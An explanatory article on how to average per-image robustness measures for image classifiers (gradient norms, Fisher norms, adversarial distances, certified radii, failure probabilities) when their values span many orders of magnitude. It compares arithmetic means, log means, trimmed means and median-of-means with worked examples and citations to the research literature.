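# How to summarise per-image robustness measures that span many orders of magnitude

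## Per-image robustness measures and why their values spread so widely

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Small changes to the picture can make it answer wrongly, and its robustness is how well it resists such changes. The most familiar measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under any change up to a fixed size. Other measures give each test image its own number. They show in more detail where a network is weak, but they produce thousands of numbers per network, which researchers must reduce to one or two to fit in a table. The choice of average matters little when the numbers are close together, but for several common measures they differ by factors of thousands or billions within one test set, and the choice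 can then decide which of two networks looks more robust.

For each image x, the network computes one real number per class, the logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. The margin g is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to the pixel values chosen to make the answer wrong, and it is usually too small for a person to notice. Its size ‖δ‖ is most often either the Euclidean length or the largest change to any single pixel.

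### The measures and their formulas

The measure that takes the least compute is the norm of the input gradient, ‖∇L(x)‖, which needs one derivative. Here L is the loss minimised in training, usually the cross-entropy L = −log p(y|x), where y is the correct class, and ∇L(x) is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. A smaller norm indicates greater robustness. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses the Euclidean norm of this gradient averaged over the data as one of its indicators, which is common practice. The local Lipschitz constant extends the idea from a point to a neighbourhood. It is the smallest K for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ holds for all u and v within some radius of x, and smaller values again indicate greater robustness. For a differentiable function with a single output, K equals the largest gradient norm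 in the neighbourhood, a standard result that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) restates for neural networks. The gradient norm at the image itself is therefore at most K.

The Fisher spectral norm looks at the predicted probabilities instead of the loss. The Fisher information matrix with respect to the input is

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ (∇log pₖ)(∇log pₖ)ᵀ,

and the measure is its largest eigenvalue, ‖F(x)‖₂. For a small perturbation δ, the predicted distribution moves by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The largest eigenvalue thus belongs to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose it as a measure that needs no attack. Small is good, with one catch: the correct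 label does not enter the formula, so an image on which the network is stably wrong also gets a small value.

Smallest adversarial distance is the most literal measure of robustness:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the answer at x + δ is not y.

A larger minimum distance d(x) means the network is more robust on image x, and d(x) is zero if the network already misclassifies the image. There is no closed form for d(x). Attack algorithms search for a short perturbation δ that causes a misclassification, so the length of the δ they find is an upper bound on d(x), as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Formal verifiers give lower bounds. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) look for the largest radius at which a solver can prove that no adversarial example exists, and they leave out images that the network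 already misclassifies.

A certified radius is also a distance, but the classifier's answer is guaranteed not to change within it, so larger is better. One common way to get it is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and takes the most frequent answer. If this answer has probability p under the noise, its probability at any other image within Euclidean distance r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the bound in equivalent form. The answer cannot change while this bound exceeds one half, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). If the runner-up class's probability is estimated separately, the radius becomes (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)], with p₁ for the winner and p₂ for the runner-up.

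The last measure drops the adversary. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, ask how often a random perturbation changes the answer. They draw X from a chosen distribution around the image, for example uniformly from all pictures within a given pixel change, and define the failure probability as

P(s(X) ≥ 0), where s is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the original answer.

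A lower failure probability is better. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) instead report the complement, the probability that the prediction stays correct, for which higher is better. Both call it probabilistic robustness. They compare the prediction with the true label, whereas Webb and colleagues compare it with the network's prediction on the unperturbed image, so the definitions differ for images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation.

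### How softmax and noise stretch the scale

Some of the spread is real variation between images. Some of it comes from the formulas, and the Fisher norm shows this most clearly. Take two classes with margin g = z₁ − z₂. Softmax gives the first class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) and the second 1 − p. Differentiating the logarithms with respect to the image gives

∇log p = (1 − p)∇g and ∇log(1 − p) = −p∇g.

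Put these into the definition of F, each weighted by its probability:

F = p(1 − p)² ∇g∇gᵀ + (1 − p)p² ∇g∇gᵀ = p(1 − p) ∇g∇gᵀ.

The matrix ∇g∇gᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖∇g‖², and so

‖F(x)‖₂ = p(1 − p) ‖∇g(x)‖².

If the gradient stays fixed and only the margin g grows, the factor p(1 − p) falls from about 0.105 at g = 2 to 0.0066 at g = 5, 0.000045 at g = 10 and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ at g = 20. For large margins the factor is very nearly e⁻ᵍ, so every additional 2.3 units of margin divide the Fisher norm by ten. The Fisher norms of two images with margins of 2 and 20 differ by a factor of about 50 million, even though their logits are equally sensitive to the pixels.

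If the margin g falls linearly, the adversarial distance is g/‖∇g‖, so the second image is ten times safer by this measure, compared with 50 million times by the Fisher norm. The spread in Fisher norms also widens when a network becomes more confident, even if its decisions stay the same. For example, doubling every logit leaves each answer and adversarial distance unchanged. But it roughly doubles the Fisher norm of an image with margin 1, because the squared gradient grows fourfold while p(1 − p) about halves, and it cuts the Fisher norm of an image with margin 10 by a factor of about 5,500.

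The same structure holds with more than two classes. Zhang and colleagues write F = JᵀBJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits and B = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends only on the probabilities. In their appendix, they bound the norm of B by twice the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ). (The version in their main text omits the factor of 2, which is necessary in the two-class case.) B is the derivative of softmax, and Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ½, so the norm of B can never exceed ½, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero. Softmax can therefore make the Fisher norm arbitrarily small but cannot inflate it, so very large values must come from J.

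In the two-class case, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇g, where p is now the probability of the correct class. For confident correct answers, the factor 1 − p shrinks as fast as the Fisher factor, from 0.12 at g = 2 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ at g = 20. For a confident mistake at g = −20, however, 1 − p is almost exactly 1 while the Fisher factor is again 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the two measures put confident mistakes at opposite ends of the scale.

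Measured gradients can show a spread of this kind. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) computed the sum of the absolute gradient values for each of 10,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For a standard ResNet-50, a widely used network, the mean was 3013 overall, 3021 for images on which a ten-step attack succeeded, and 0.030 for the roughly 25 images on which it failed. At least one image must lie at or below the lower group mean and at least one at or above the higher, so the values span a factor of 100,000 or more. The gap between group means was smaller for two other models. The corresponding means were 546 and 3983 for a standard Swin-B, a transformer network, and 11.78 and 86.82 for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. Each pair differs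 by a factor of about seven, though group means do not show how much the images within a group differ.

Failure probabilities spread widely, independently of softmax, because they fall very quickly as the distance to the decision boundary grows. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The noise crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), which is 0.023 at d = 2σ, 0.00003 at 4σ, 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ at 8σ and 6 × 10⁻⁵⁸ at 16σ. An eightfold increase in distance, from 2σ to 16σ, therefore lowers the probability by more than 55 orders of magnitude. Counting failures among random samples cannot estimate probabilities that small, so Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method keeps the tenth of the samples that come closest to failure, generates new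 samples from those, and repeats until the samples cross the boundary. Each round multiplies the estimate by about one tenth. The method stops at exp(−250), around 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and returns zero for anything smaller.

Randomized smoothing uses the same formula in reverse, converting a noise probability p into a certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Failure probabilities (1 − p) of 0.023 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ become radii of 2σ and 8σ. The number of orders of magnitude that a set of images spans therefore depends partly on whether the researcher reports probabilities or the equivalent radii.

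### Upper tails, spreads towards zero and bounded scales

In probability theory, a distribution is heavy-tailed when its upper tail thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. Authors sometimes use the term more loosely for all data that span many orders of magnitude. The practical symptom of a heavy tail is that a few very large values make up much of the total. If the logarithms of a measure follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the top 1% of images contribute about 49% of the sum, and therefore about half of the arithmetic mean. With a standard deviation of a fifth of an order of magnitude, they contribute about 3%.

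A long spread towards zero can cover just as many orders of magnitude without any image dominating the sum, because the unusually small values add almost nothing to it. For the standard ResNet-50 above, including the roughly 25 images with tiny gradients lowers the mean from 3021 to 3013. The softmax factor produces this kind of spread in the Fisher norm.

Taking reciprocals turns one into the other. Suppose ten images have gradient norm 1, nine of them with margin 2 and one with margin 20. Their mean Fisher norm is 0.094, close to the 0.105 it would be if all ten had margin 2. The mean of the reciprocals is about 48 million, compared with 9.5 if all ten had margin 2, and almost all of it comes from the one confident image. This matters because Zhang and colleagues average both the norm and its reciprocal, and the two averages do not always rank networks the same way.

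Bounded measures cannot have a heavy upper tail. A failure probability never exceeds 1, so in a test set of 1,000 images no single image can add more than 0.001 to the mean. Certified radii from smoothing are bounded too, because researchers estimate p from finitely many noisy copies. If all 100,000 copies agree, the 99.9% confidence limit on p is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. The search procedure also limits adversarial distances. Bosman and colleagues tested radii from 0.001 to 0.399 on their first set of networks, so the positive values they could report differ by at most a factor of about 400. People who loosely call such data heavy-tailed usually mean that the values spread far towards zero on a log scale. That spread also depends on whether one reports the probability of failure or of success. Failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶⁰ are 54 orders of magnitude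 apart, but the matching values of probabilistic robustness are both 1 to five decimal places, and taking their logarithms does not separate them.

### The candidate summaries on five numbers

If five images have the values 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 1000, the arithmetic mean is 1001.11 / 5, or about 200. Four of the five values are far below that.

The geometric mean averages the logarithms and then undoes the logarithm. The base-10 logs are −4, −2, −1, 0 and 3, which average −0.8, so the geometric mean is 10 to the power −0.8, or 0.16. The median is the middle value, 0.1. The geometric mean and the median are equal when the logs are symmetric around their centre, but these logs are slightly lopsided, so the two differ a little. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. The reciprocals are 10,000, 100, 10, 1 and 0.001, which average about 2022, so the harmonic mean is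 0.00049. For positive numbers, the harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, which is never larger than the arithmetic mean.

The log standard deviation is the ordinary standard deviation of the logs. With the usual division by n − 1, it is 2.59 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to a factor of 10 to the power 2.59, or about 390, on the original scale. Dividing and multiplying the geometric mean of 0.16 by this factor gives a range from about 0.0004 to about 60. The ordinary standard deviation of the raw values is 447, which gives a range of 200 ± 447. This range extends below zero, although norms and distances cannot be negative.

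Changing one value at a time shows what each summary responds to.

| Summary | Original five values | Largest value ten times larger | Smallest value ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 200 | 2000 | 200 |
| Geometric mean | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.00049 | 0.00049 | 0.00005 |
| Log standard deviation | 2.59 | 2.97 | 2.92 |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest value, and the harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest. The geometric mean changes by the same factor, about 1.6, whether the largest or the smallest value changes, and the median does not change. The geometric and harmonic means need special treatment for zeros, which is a problem for any measure that a computer may round to zero.

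Researchers summarise these values in three ways. Some report the arithmetic mean because they think the total matters, so an image with a thousand times the sensitivity or risk should get a thousand times the weight. Others report the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms because they think such values differ by ratios, so a tenfold change should have the same weight at 0.001 as at 1000. A third group reports quantiles, threshold curves or whole distributions because they think one average hides too much. Scionis and colleagues argue this for adversarial distances, on the ground that the curves of two networks can cross.

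## The case for the arithmetic mean, and where it fails

The arithmetic mean of a set of failure probabilities is itself a failure probability. Suppose a test set has n images, and image i fails with probability pᵢ under a random perturbation. Someone who picks an image at random and perturbs it at random will see a failure with probability

P(failure) = (1/n)p₁ + (1/n)p₂ + … + (1/n)pₙ,

which is the arithmetic mean of the pᵢ. This is the best reason to use the mean, since medians and geometric means do not in general predict how often a network will fail.

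Suppose network A fails with probability 0.001 on every image, while network B fails with probability 10⁻¹² on 99% of images and 0.5 on the other 1%. In a million random trials, A fails about 1,000 times and B about 5,000 times. The arithmetic means, 0.001 for A and 0.005 for B, correctly rank A as safer. The geometric means, 0.001 and 1.3 × 10⁻¹², would make B look about 800 million times safer than A.

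The arithmetic mean also has a concrete interpretation for other measures. A small perturbation of length ε raises the loss by at most about ε‖∇L(x)‖, so ε times the mean gradient norm approximates the average worst-case rise in loss. Similarly, ½ε² times the mean Fisher spectral norm approximates the average worst-case shift in the predicted distribution. The mean adversarial distance equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, and the mean certified radius equals the area under the corresponding curve for certified accuracy.

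The arithmetic mean is also convenient because the mean of a whole test set is the average of its subsets' means, weighted by size. Geometric means combine in the same way on the log scale, but the subsets' medians do not determine the overall median. The arithmetic mean also needs no special treatment for zeros. Replacing a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ with zero changes the mean by at most 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

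Finally, a rare image with a very high failure probability or gradient norm visibly raises the mean. This helps only when large values are bad. For distances and radii, the most vulnerable images have the smallest values, which hardly affect the mean.

### The mean in recent papers

Averages over images are still common. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants for 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They plot the mean and standard deviation for an ordinary network and for one trained to have small derivatives. The mean works well here. At the smallest radius, 1/256, the ordinary network's bounds run from 14.6 to 21.1, with an arithmetic mean of 17.5, a geometric mean of 17.4 and a median of 17.3. The other network's bounds all lie between 5.5 and 9.7, so any reasonable summary ranks the two networks the same way.

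Their certified radii show how little a small value affects the mean. The second network's radii average 0.0122, and leaving out the most vulnerable image, whose radius is 0.0013, raises the mean only to 0.0128.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) tests a classifier that compares each image with one learned example per class. It reports the mean Euclidean length of the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for short perturbations that change the classifier's label. Adding a training penalty on how far the network stretches distances raises this mean from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST but leaves it at 0.194 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The error bars give the standard deviation across five cross-validation folds, so they measure how reproducible the mean is, not how much the lengths vary between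 images.

A mean can meet a target even when many individual values miss it. In the same paper, the penalty targets a stretch ratio of at most 0.032. The mean ratio on MNIST is 0.028, but 25% of the sampled pairs exceed the target.

A mean also cannot include an image on which the attack finds no adversarial perturbation. Leaving such images out can make a weak attack look better than it is, as happened in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which averages only over correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, the mean perturbation length is 1.12 for the paper's own attack and 1.76 for Carlini–Wagner. But with perturbations of length up to 3, the paper's attack reduces accuracy to 0%, while Carlini–Wagner leaves it at 46.8%. If both sets of figures come from the same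 images, the accuracies at the five lengths tested imply that the Carlini–Wagner mean would have been at least 2.1 had the attack succeeded on every image.

### A lognormal example

The distances and Lipschitz bounds in these papers mostly have modest spreads. As an example of a wide spread, suppose the values are lognormal, meaning that their natural logs are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation s = 3. The median is 1, and about two thirds of images have values between 1/20 and 20. The standard deviation of the base-10 logs is 1.3, half that of the five numbers in the previous section.

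Everything follows from one identity. If φ(z; m) is the normal density with mean m and standard deviation s, then completing the square in the exponent gives

eᶻ φ(z; 0) = exp(s²/2) φ(z; s²).

The left side is the contribution to the mean from images whose log is z. The contributions therefore add up to exp(s²/2), and they follow a normal curve centred at s², which is s standard deviations above the centre of the images themselves. With s = 3 this gives the following figures:

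- The mean is e^4.5, or 90 times the median.
- The log of the mean is 4.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the centre, so Φ(1.5) = 93% of images lie below the mean.
- The top 1% of images start 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the images, which is 0.67 below the centre of the contributions. They supply Φ(0.67), or 75%, of the total.
- The average square is exp(2s²), so the variance divided by the squared mean is exp(s²) − 1 = 8,102. The standard deviation is the square root of this, or 90 times the mean.
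- The standard error of a mean over n independent images is the standard deviation divided by √n. For 500 images it is 90/22.4, or about 400% of the mean.

These figures worsen quickly as the spread grows.

| Standard deviation of natural logs | Mean divided by median | Images below the mean | Share of total from top 1% | Relative standard error, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 69% | 9% | 6% |
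| 2 | 7.4 | 84% | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | 90 | 93% | 75% | 403% |

With s = 3, estimating the arithmetic mean with a relative standard error of 10% would require about 810,000 images. With the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, the relative standard error would be 40%. The mean of the logs can be estimated precisely with far fewer images.

The errors are also lopsided. About 37% of samples of 500 images contain nothing from the top 0.2% of the distribution, and the means of those samples average 45% of the true mean. A few other samples contain an enormous value, and their means overshoot the true mean by a large factor.

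Researchers cannot see the full size of this error in their own data. For non-negative numbers, the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum, so the sample standard deviation is at most √n times the sample mean. The estimated standard error is therefore never more than 100% of the sample mean, even when the true figure is 400%. The five numbers in the previous section nearly reach this limit, with a mean of 200 and a standard error of 447/√5, or about 200.

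If only one fixed test set matters, the mean over that set has no sampling error. When the same images are difficult for two networks, part of the sampling error cancels when the networks are compared on those images. But a few images can still determine the result of the comparison.

"Mean plus or minus standard deviation" fails for the same reason. In the lognormal example it is 90 ± 8,103, which extends far below zero, as the range for the five numbers did. The standard deviation is calculated from squared distances from the mean, so a few huge values largely determine it, and the interval extends by that amount on both sides of the mean. The interval holds about 68% of the values for normal data, but 99.9% here. Its lower end is negative whenever the standard deviation exceeds the mean. For a lognormal, this happens once s passes √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83, which corresponds to a typical variation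 by a factor of 2.3.

### When the mean does not exist

A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, however large. A Pareto distribution may have neither. Its upper tail is a power law,

P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α for x ≥ x₀,

where α is the tail index. The mean is the integral of αx₀^α x^(−α) from x₀ to infinity. This equals αx₀/(α − 1) if α is above 1 and diverges otherwise. As Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2011) note, an index between 1 and 2 gives a finite mean with infinite variance, and at or below 1 both are infinite.

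When the true mean is infinite, the sample mean is still finite, but it keeps growing with the sample size. With α = 0.5, ten times as many images typically give a mean about ten times as large.

When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the sample mean converges, but slowly. *Asymptotic theory and statistical inference for the samples problems with heavy-tailed data* (2025) gives the rate as n^(1/α), which is how fast the random error of the sum grows, so the error of the mean shrinks like n^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.5, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many images, compared with 100 times when the variance is finite.

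Robustness measures are most likely to have such tails when they are reciprocals. If the distance d(x) to the decision boundary has a positive density at zero, the chance that 1/d(x) exceeds t is proportional to 1/t for large t. This is a tail index of 1, so the mean reciprocal distance is infinite. The reciprocal of the Fisher spectral norm, which Zhang and colleagues average, grows like eᵍ, where g is the margin. Suppose the logit gradients are fixed and the margins have an exponential upper tail, so that margins above any high threshold exceed it by m on average. The reciprocals then have a tail index of 1/m, and their mean is infinite if m is at least 1.

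The bootstrap, the usual way of putting an error bar on a mean, also fails when the variance is infinite. It draws n values from the sample with replacement, computes their mean, repeats this many times and takes the spread of these means as the uncertainty. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that for a broad class of distributions with infinite variance, the result stays random however large the sample grows, so two researchers with equally large samples can get quite different error bars.

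This happens because the largest values dominate the sum. In each resample, the largest value has a 37% chance of being missing, a 37% chance of appearing once and a 26% chance of appearing more than once. If it makes up half the total, the resampled means depend mostly on how many times it was drawn. *On the Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (Knight, 1989) gave a second proof, using a large-sample approximation to the bootstrap distribution. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proved that even a mild form of the bootstrap needs finite variance to work with probability one.

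The bootstrap can be modified for heavy-tailed data, but the modifications require extra choices. *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) describes a version that draws only m of the n values, with m/n shrinking towards zero as n grows, so the researcher must choose m. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) fits a model to the tail and resamples from it, so the result depends on the model. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) proposes tests for whether the bootstrap is valid.

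*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) rules out a general solution. It considers a class of distributions with finite means that includes every possible value of the mean and all mixtures of its members. If a test of whether the mean has a particular value wrongly rejects a true value at most 5% of the time across the whole class, it also rejects a false value at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

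The proof relies on rare values that a sample will probably miss. Suppose a measure averages 1, and someone replaces one image in a million with an image whose value is 100 million. The mean rises to about 101, but 99.95% of samples of 500 images contain no such image and look the same as before. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, applies the argument to non-negative variables and concludes that no useful upper confidence limit for the mean exists without further assumptions. Lower limits are still possible, because one can cap all values at some level and compute a lower limit for the mean of the capped values. A sample can therefore show that a network's mean sensitivity is high, but showing that the mean is low also requires a limit on the tail.

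### Bounded measures

Defenders of the mean can reply that most robustness measures do have such a limit. A failure probability lies between 0 and 1, so its mean always exists and its standard deviation is at most 0.5. With 500 images, the standard error is at most 0.022. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded variables, puts the 95% upper confidence limit for the true mean at the sample mean plus 0.055, whatever the distribution. Adversarial distances have a limit too. MNIST images have 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so no two images are more than √784 = 28 apart in Euclidean distance.

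This reply answers the infinite-mean objection, but it guarantees only absolute precision. Suppose all 500 sampled images have failure probabilities near zero. If 0.6% of all images failed with certainty, a sample of 500 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so no valid 95% upper limit on the mean can be lower than about 0.006. Computing each image's probability down to 10⁻¹⁰⁹ does not lower this limit. Showing that the mean is below one in a million would take about three million images.

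For gradients, the limit may be too large to be useful. Over the fixed range of pixel values, an ordinary network's gradient has a maximum size. The simplest bound on this maximum is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. For Xu and Sivaranjani's MNIST network with small derivatives, this product is 236, and the local bounds run from 5.5 to 60. For one of their random 60-layer networks, the product is 4.3 × 10²¹, while the gradient norm at the point they tested is 6.3 × 10⁻⁶. The reciprocal of a measure has no upper limit if the measure can approach zero.

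### Trimmed means and median-of-means

A trimmed mean, as *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) describes it, removes the extreme observations and averages the rest. This makes it much more stable than the ordinary mean, but it may remove the images that justified using a mean. Its value also depends on how many images the researcher drops. In the lognormal example, trimming 1% of images from each end reduces the mean from 90 to 23 times the median, and trimming 5% from each end reduces it to 9. For the hypothetical network B, trimming 1% from each end removes every image with a failure probability of 0.5 and leaves a trimmed mean of 10⁻¹², which describes the typical images.

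Median-of-means keeps all the images. It splits them into k groups of about equal size, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. An extreme image can distort only its own group's average, so the median remains reasonable as long as most of the averages are. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) proves that with about 8 ln(1/δ) groups, the error is at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of images. If the variance is known only to be finite, the best general guarantee for the ordinary mean is essentially σ√(1/(δn)), which grows much faster as δ shrinks.

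Median-of-means has a tighter error bound than the ordinary mean only at high confidence. At 99.9% confidence, the bounds are 15σ/√n for median-of-means and 32σ/√n for the ordinary mean. At 95%, they are 9.8σ/√n and 4.5σ/√n, so the ordinary mean has the tighter bound. The two bounds are equal at about 99.4% confidence.

Median-of-means has other drawbacks. The number of groups depends on the chosen confidence level, so the estimate does too. Lugosi and Mendelson note that no estimator can avoid this if it assumes only finite variance. The estimate also depends on how the images are assigned to groups. On data with finite third moments, where the ordinary mean works in large samples, the variance of median-of-means is π/2 times that of the mean, which makes its error bars about 25% wider. However, a version of its guarantee still holds when the variance is infinite but the tail is light enough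 for the mean to exist, although the error then shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

For very skewed data, the estimate also tends to be too low. If 500 images from the lognormal example are split into 25 groups of 20, about half the groups contain no image from the top 3.4% of the distribution, and the averages of those groups are about an eighth of the true mean. The median of the 25 averages is therefore usually far below the true mean. The guarantee still holds, but σ is 90 times the mean, so at 99.9% confidence it allows an error of 60 times the mean. A lower bound in the same survey shows that no estimator assuming only finite variance can guarantee an error below about 10 times the mean in this case.

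Estimating the mean much more precisely requires assuming a shape for the distribution. If the values are lognormal, the arithmetic mean can be estimated as exp(mean + variance/2), using the mean and variance of the logs. With 500 images and s = 3, the standard error of the exponent is √(s²/n + s⁴/(2n)) = 0.31, so the estimate is typically within a factor of about 1.4 of the true mean. But three quarters of that mean comes from the top 1% of images. A sample of 500 contains about five of these, too few to check well whether the lognormal shape holds there.

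## The case for the mean and standard deviation of logarithms

With 500 images from the lognormal example (s = 3), the arithmetic mean has a relative standard error of about 400%. The mean of the logs has a standard error of 3/√500 = 0.134, which is about 14% of the geometric mean, since e^0.134 ≈ 1.14. This precision helps only readers who want the geometric mean. Supporters of logs want it because they think ratios are the natural way to compare sensitivities and distances.

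### Ratios, units and reciprocals

Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), writing about pharmacology in *Analyzing lognormal data*, recommend ratios for comparing quantities that are always positive, have a meaningful zero and can be converted between units by multiplication. If a drug raises a measurement from 5 to 10 in one patient and from 10 to 20 in another, a pharmacologist would call the effects identical because both measurements doubled, even though the differences are 5 and 10. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so in base 10 every doubling adds about 0.30.

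Positive gradient norms, Fisher norms and adversarial distances fit this description. If retraining halves the gradient norm of every image, the arithmetic and geometric means both halve. The two means can differ in how they change when the effect varies between images. Suppose nine images have norm 1 and a tenth has norm 1,000, and retraining halves the nine smaller norms and doubles the largest. The geometric mean falls by 43%, while the arithmetic mean nearly doubles.

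Logs also suit measures that are themselves products. With two classes, the Fisher spectral norm is p(1 − p)‖∇g‖², so

ln‖F(x)‖₂ = ln[p(1 − p)] + 2 ln‖∇g(x)‖.

When a robustness measure is the product of a confidence factor and a logit-gradient factor, the mean of its logarithm over images is the sum of the mean logarithms of the two factors. A researcher can therefore work out how much of the gap between two networks comes from their confidence and how much from the gradients of their logits. The arithmetic mean of the raw values doesn't split this way, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

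Changing units shifts all the logs by the same amount. For example, rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 makes gradients with respect to them 255 times smaller. This rescaling subtracts 2.41 from every base-10 log, and so from every network's log mean, but doesn't change the gaps between networks' log means or the log standard deviations. Ratios between arithmetic means also stay the same when units change, so this alone is not a reason to prefer logs.

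Logs have an advantage when distances are rescaled by a different factor for each image. Suppose a researcher compares two networks on the same images and divides each adversarial distance by the image's Euclidean length. For each image, this subtracts the same number from both networks' log distances, so the difference between their mean logs does not change. The ratio of their arithmetic means can change, however, and so can which network has the larger mean.

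Raising every value to the same positive power also leaves the ranking of networks by mean logarithm unchanged, because log xᵖ = p log x. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on whether a measure uses a norm or its square. Suppose one network has gradient norms of 1 and 9, and another has 6 and 6. The first has the smaller mean norm (5 against 6) but the larger mean square (41 against 36). Its geometric mean is smaller for both the norms (3 against 6) and the squares (9 against 36).

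Taking reciprocals (the power −1) flips the sign of the log mean and leaves the log standard deviation unchanged, because log(1/x) = −log x. The network with the lowest log mean sensitivity therefore always has the highest log mean inverse sensitivity. With arithmetic means, the two rankings can disagree. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found a mean Fisher norm of 0.61 for the transformer ViT-B-16 and 0.77 for ResNet18, so the transformer appears less sensitive. The mean reciprocals were 77 for ViT-B-16 and 125 for ResNet18, which makes ResNet18 appear less sensitive.

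Log means would give a single ranking, but it can't always be worked out from the published averages. The geometric mean lies between the harmonic and arithmetic means, so it is between 0.008 (1/125) and 0.77 for ResNet18 and between 0.013 (1/77) and 0.61 for ViT-B-16, and either network's could be lower. But VGG16's geometric mean is at most 0.09 and DenseNet121's is at least 0.19, so VGG16 is more robust than DenseNet121 on this scale.

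All of these properties require strictly positive values, and adding an offset to deal with zeros breaks them.

### How to read "−3.2 ± 1.1"

Suppose a table gives a network's Fisher norms as −3.2 ± 1.1, the mean and standard deviation of their base-10 logs over 500 images. The geometric mean is 10 to the power −3.2, or about 0.00063. The standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 10 to the power 1.1, or about 12.6. Dividing and multiplying the geometric mean by this factor gives the range for typical images.

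| Quantity | Base-10 logs | Original scale |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | −3.2 | 0.00063 |
| Middle 68% of images | −4.3 to −2.1 | 0.00005 to 0.0079 |
| Middle 95% of images | −5.4 to −1.0 | 0.000004 to 0.1 |
| 95% confidence interval for the centre | −3.30 to −3.10 | 0.00051 to 0.00079 |

The 68% and 95% ranges assume that the logs are roughly normal. They describe how much the images differ, so they do not shrink as the number of images grows. The confidence interval does shrink, because it uses the standard error, 1.1/√500 = 0.049. A table should say whether "±" gives the standard deviation or the standard error. It should also state the base of the logarithm, since the same data in natural logs are −7.4 ± 2.5.

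Motulsky and colleagues prefer to report the geometric mean "multiplied or divided by" the factor, which here would be 0.00063 ×/÷ 12.6. *Single‐trial log transformation is optimal in frequency analysis of resting EEG alpha* uses the same notation for brain recordings, where 100 ×/÷ 2 means a range from 50 to 200. The factor 12.6 is a valid description of the spread of the original values, but it has no units and is not their standard deviation. Reporting it is therefore compatible with Emmett's (2018) warning in *Transformations* that the standard deviation of logs "cannot be back-transformed".

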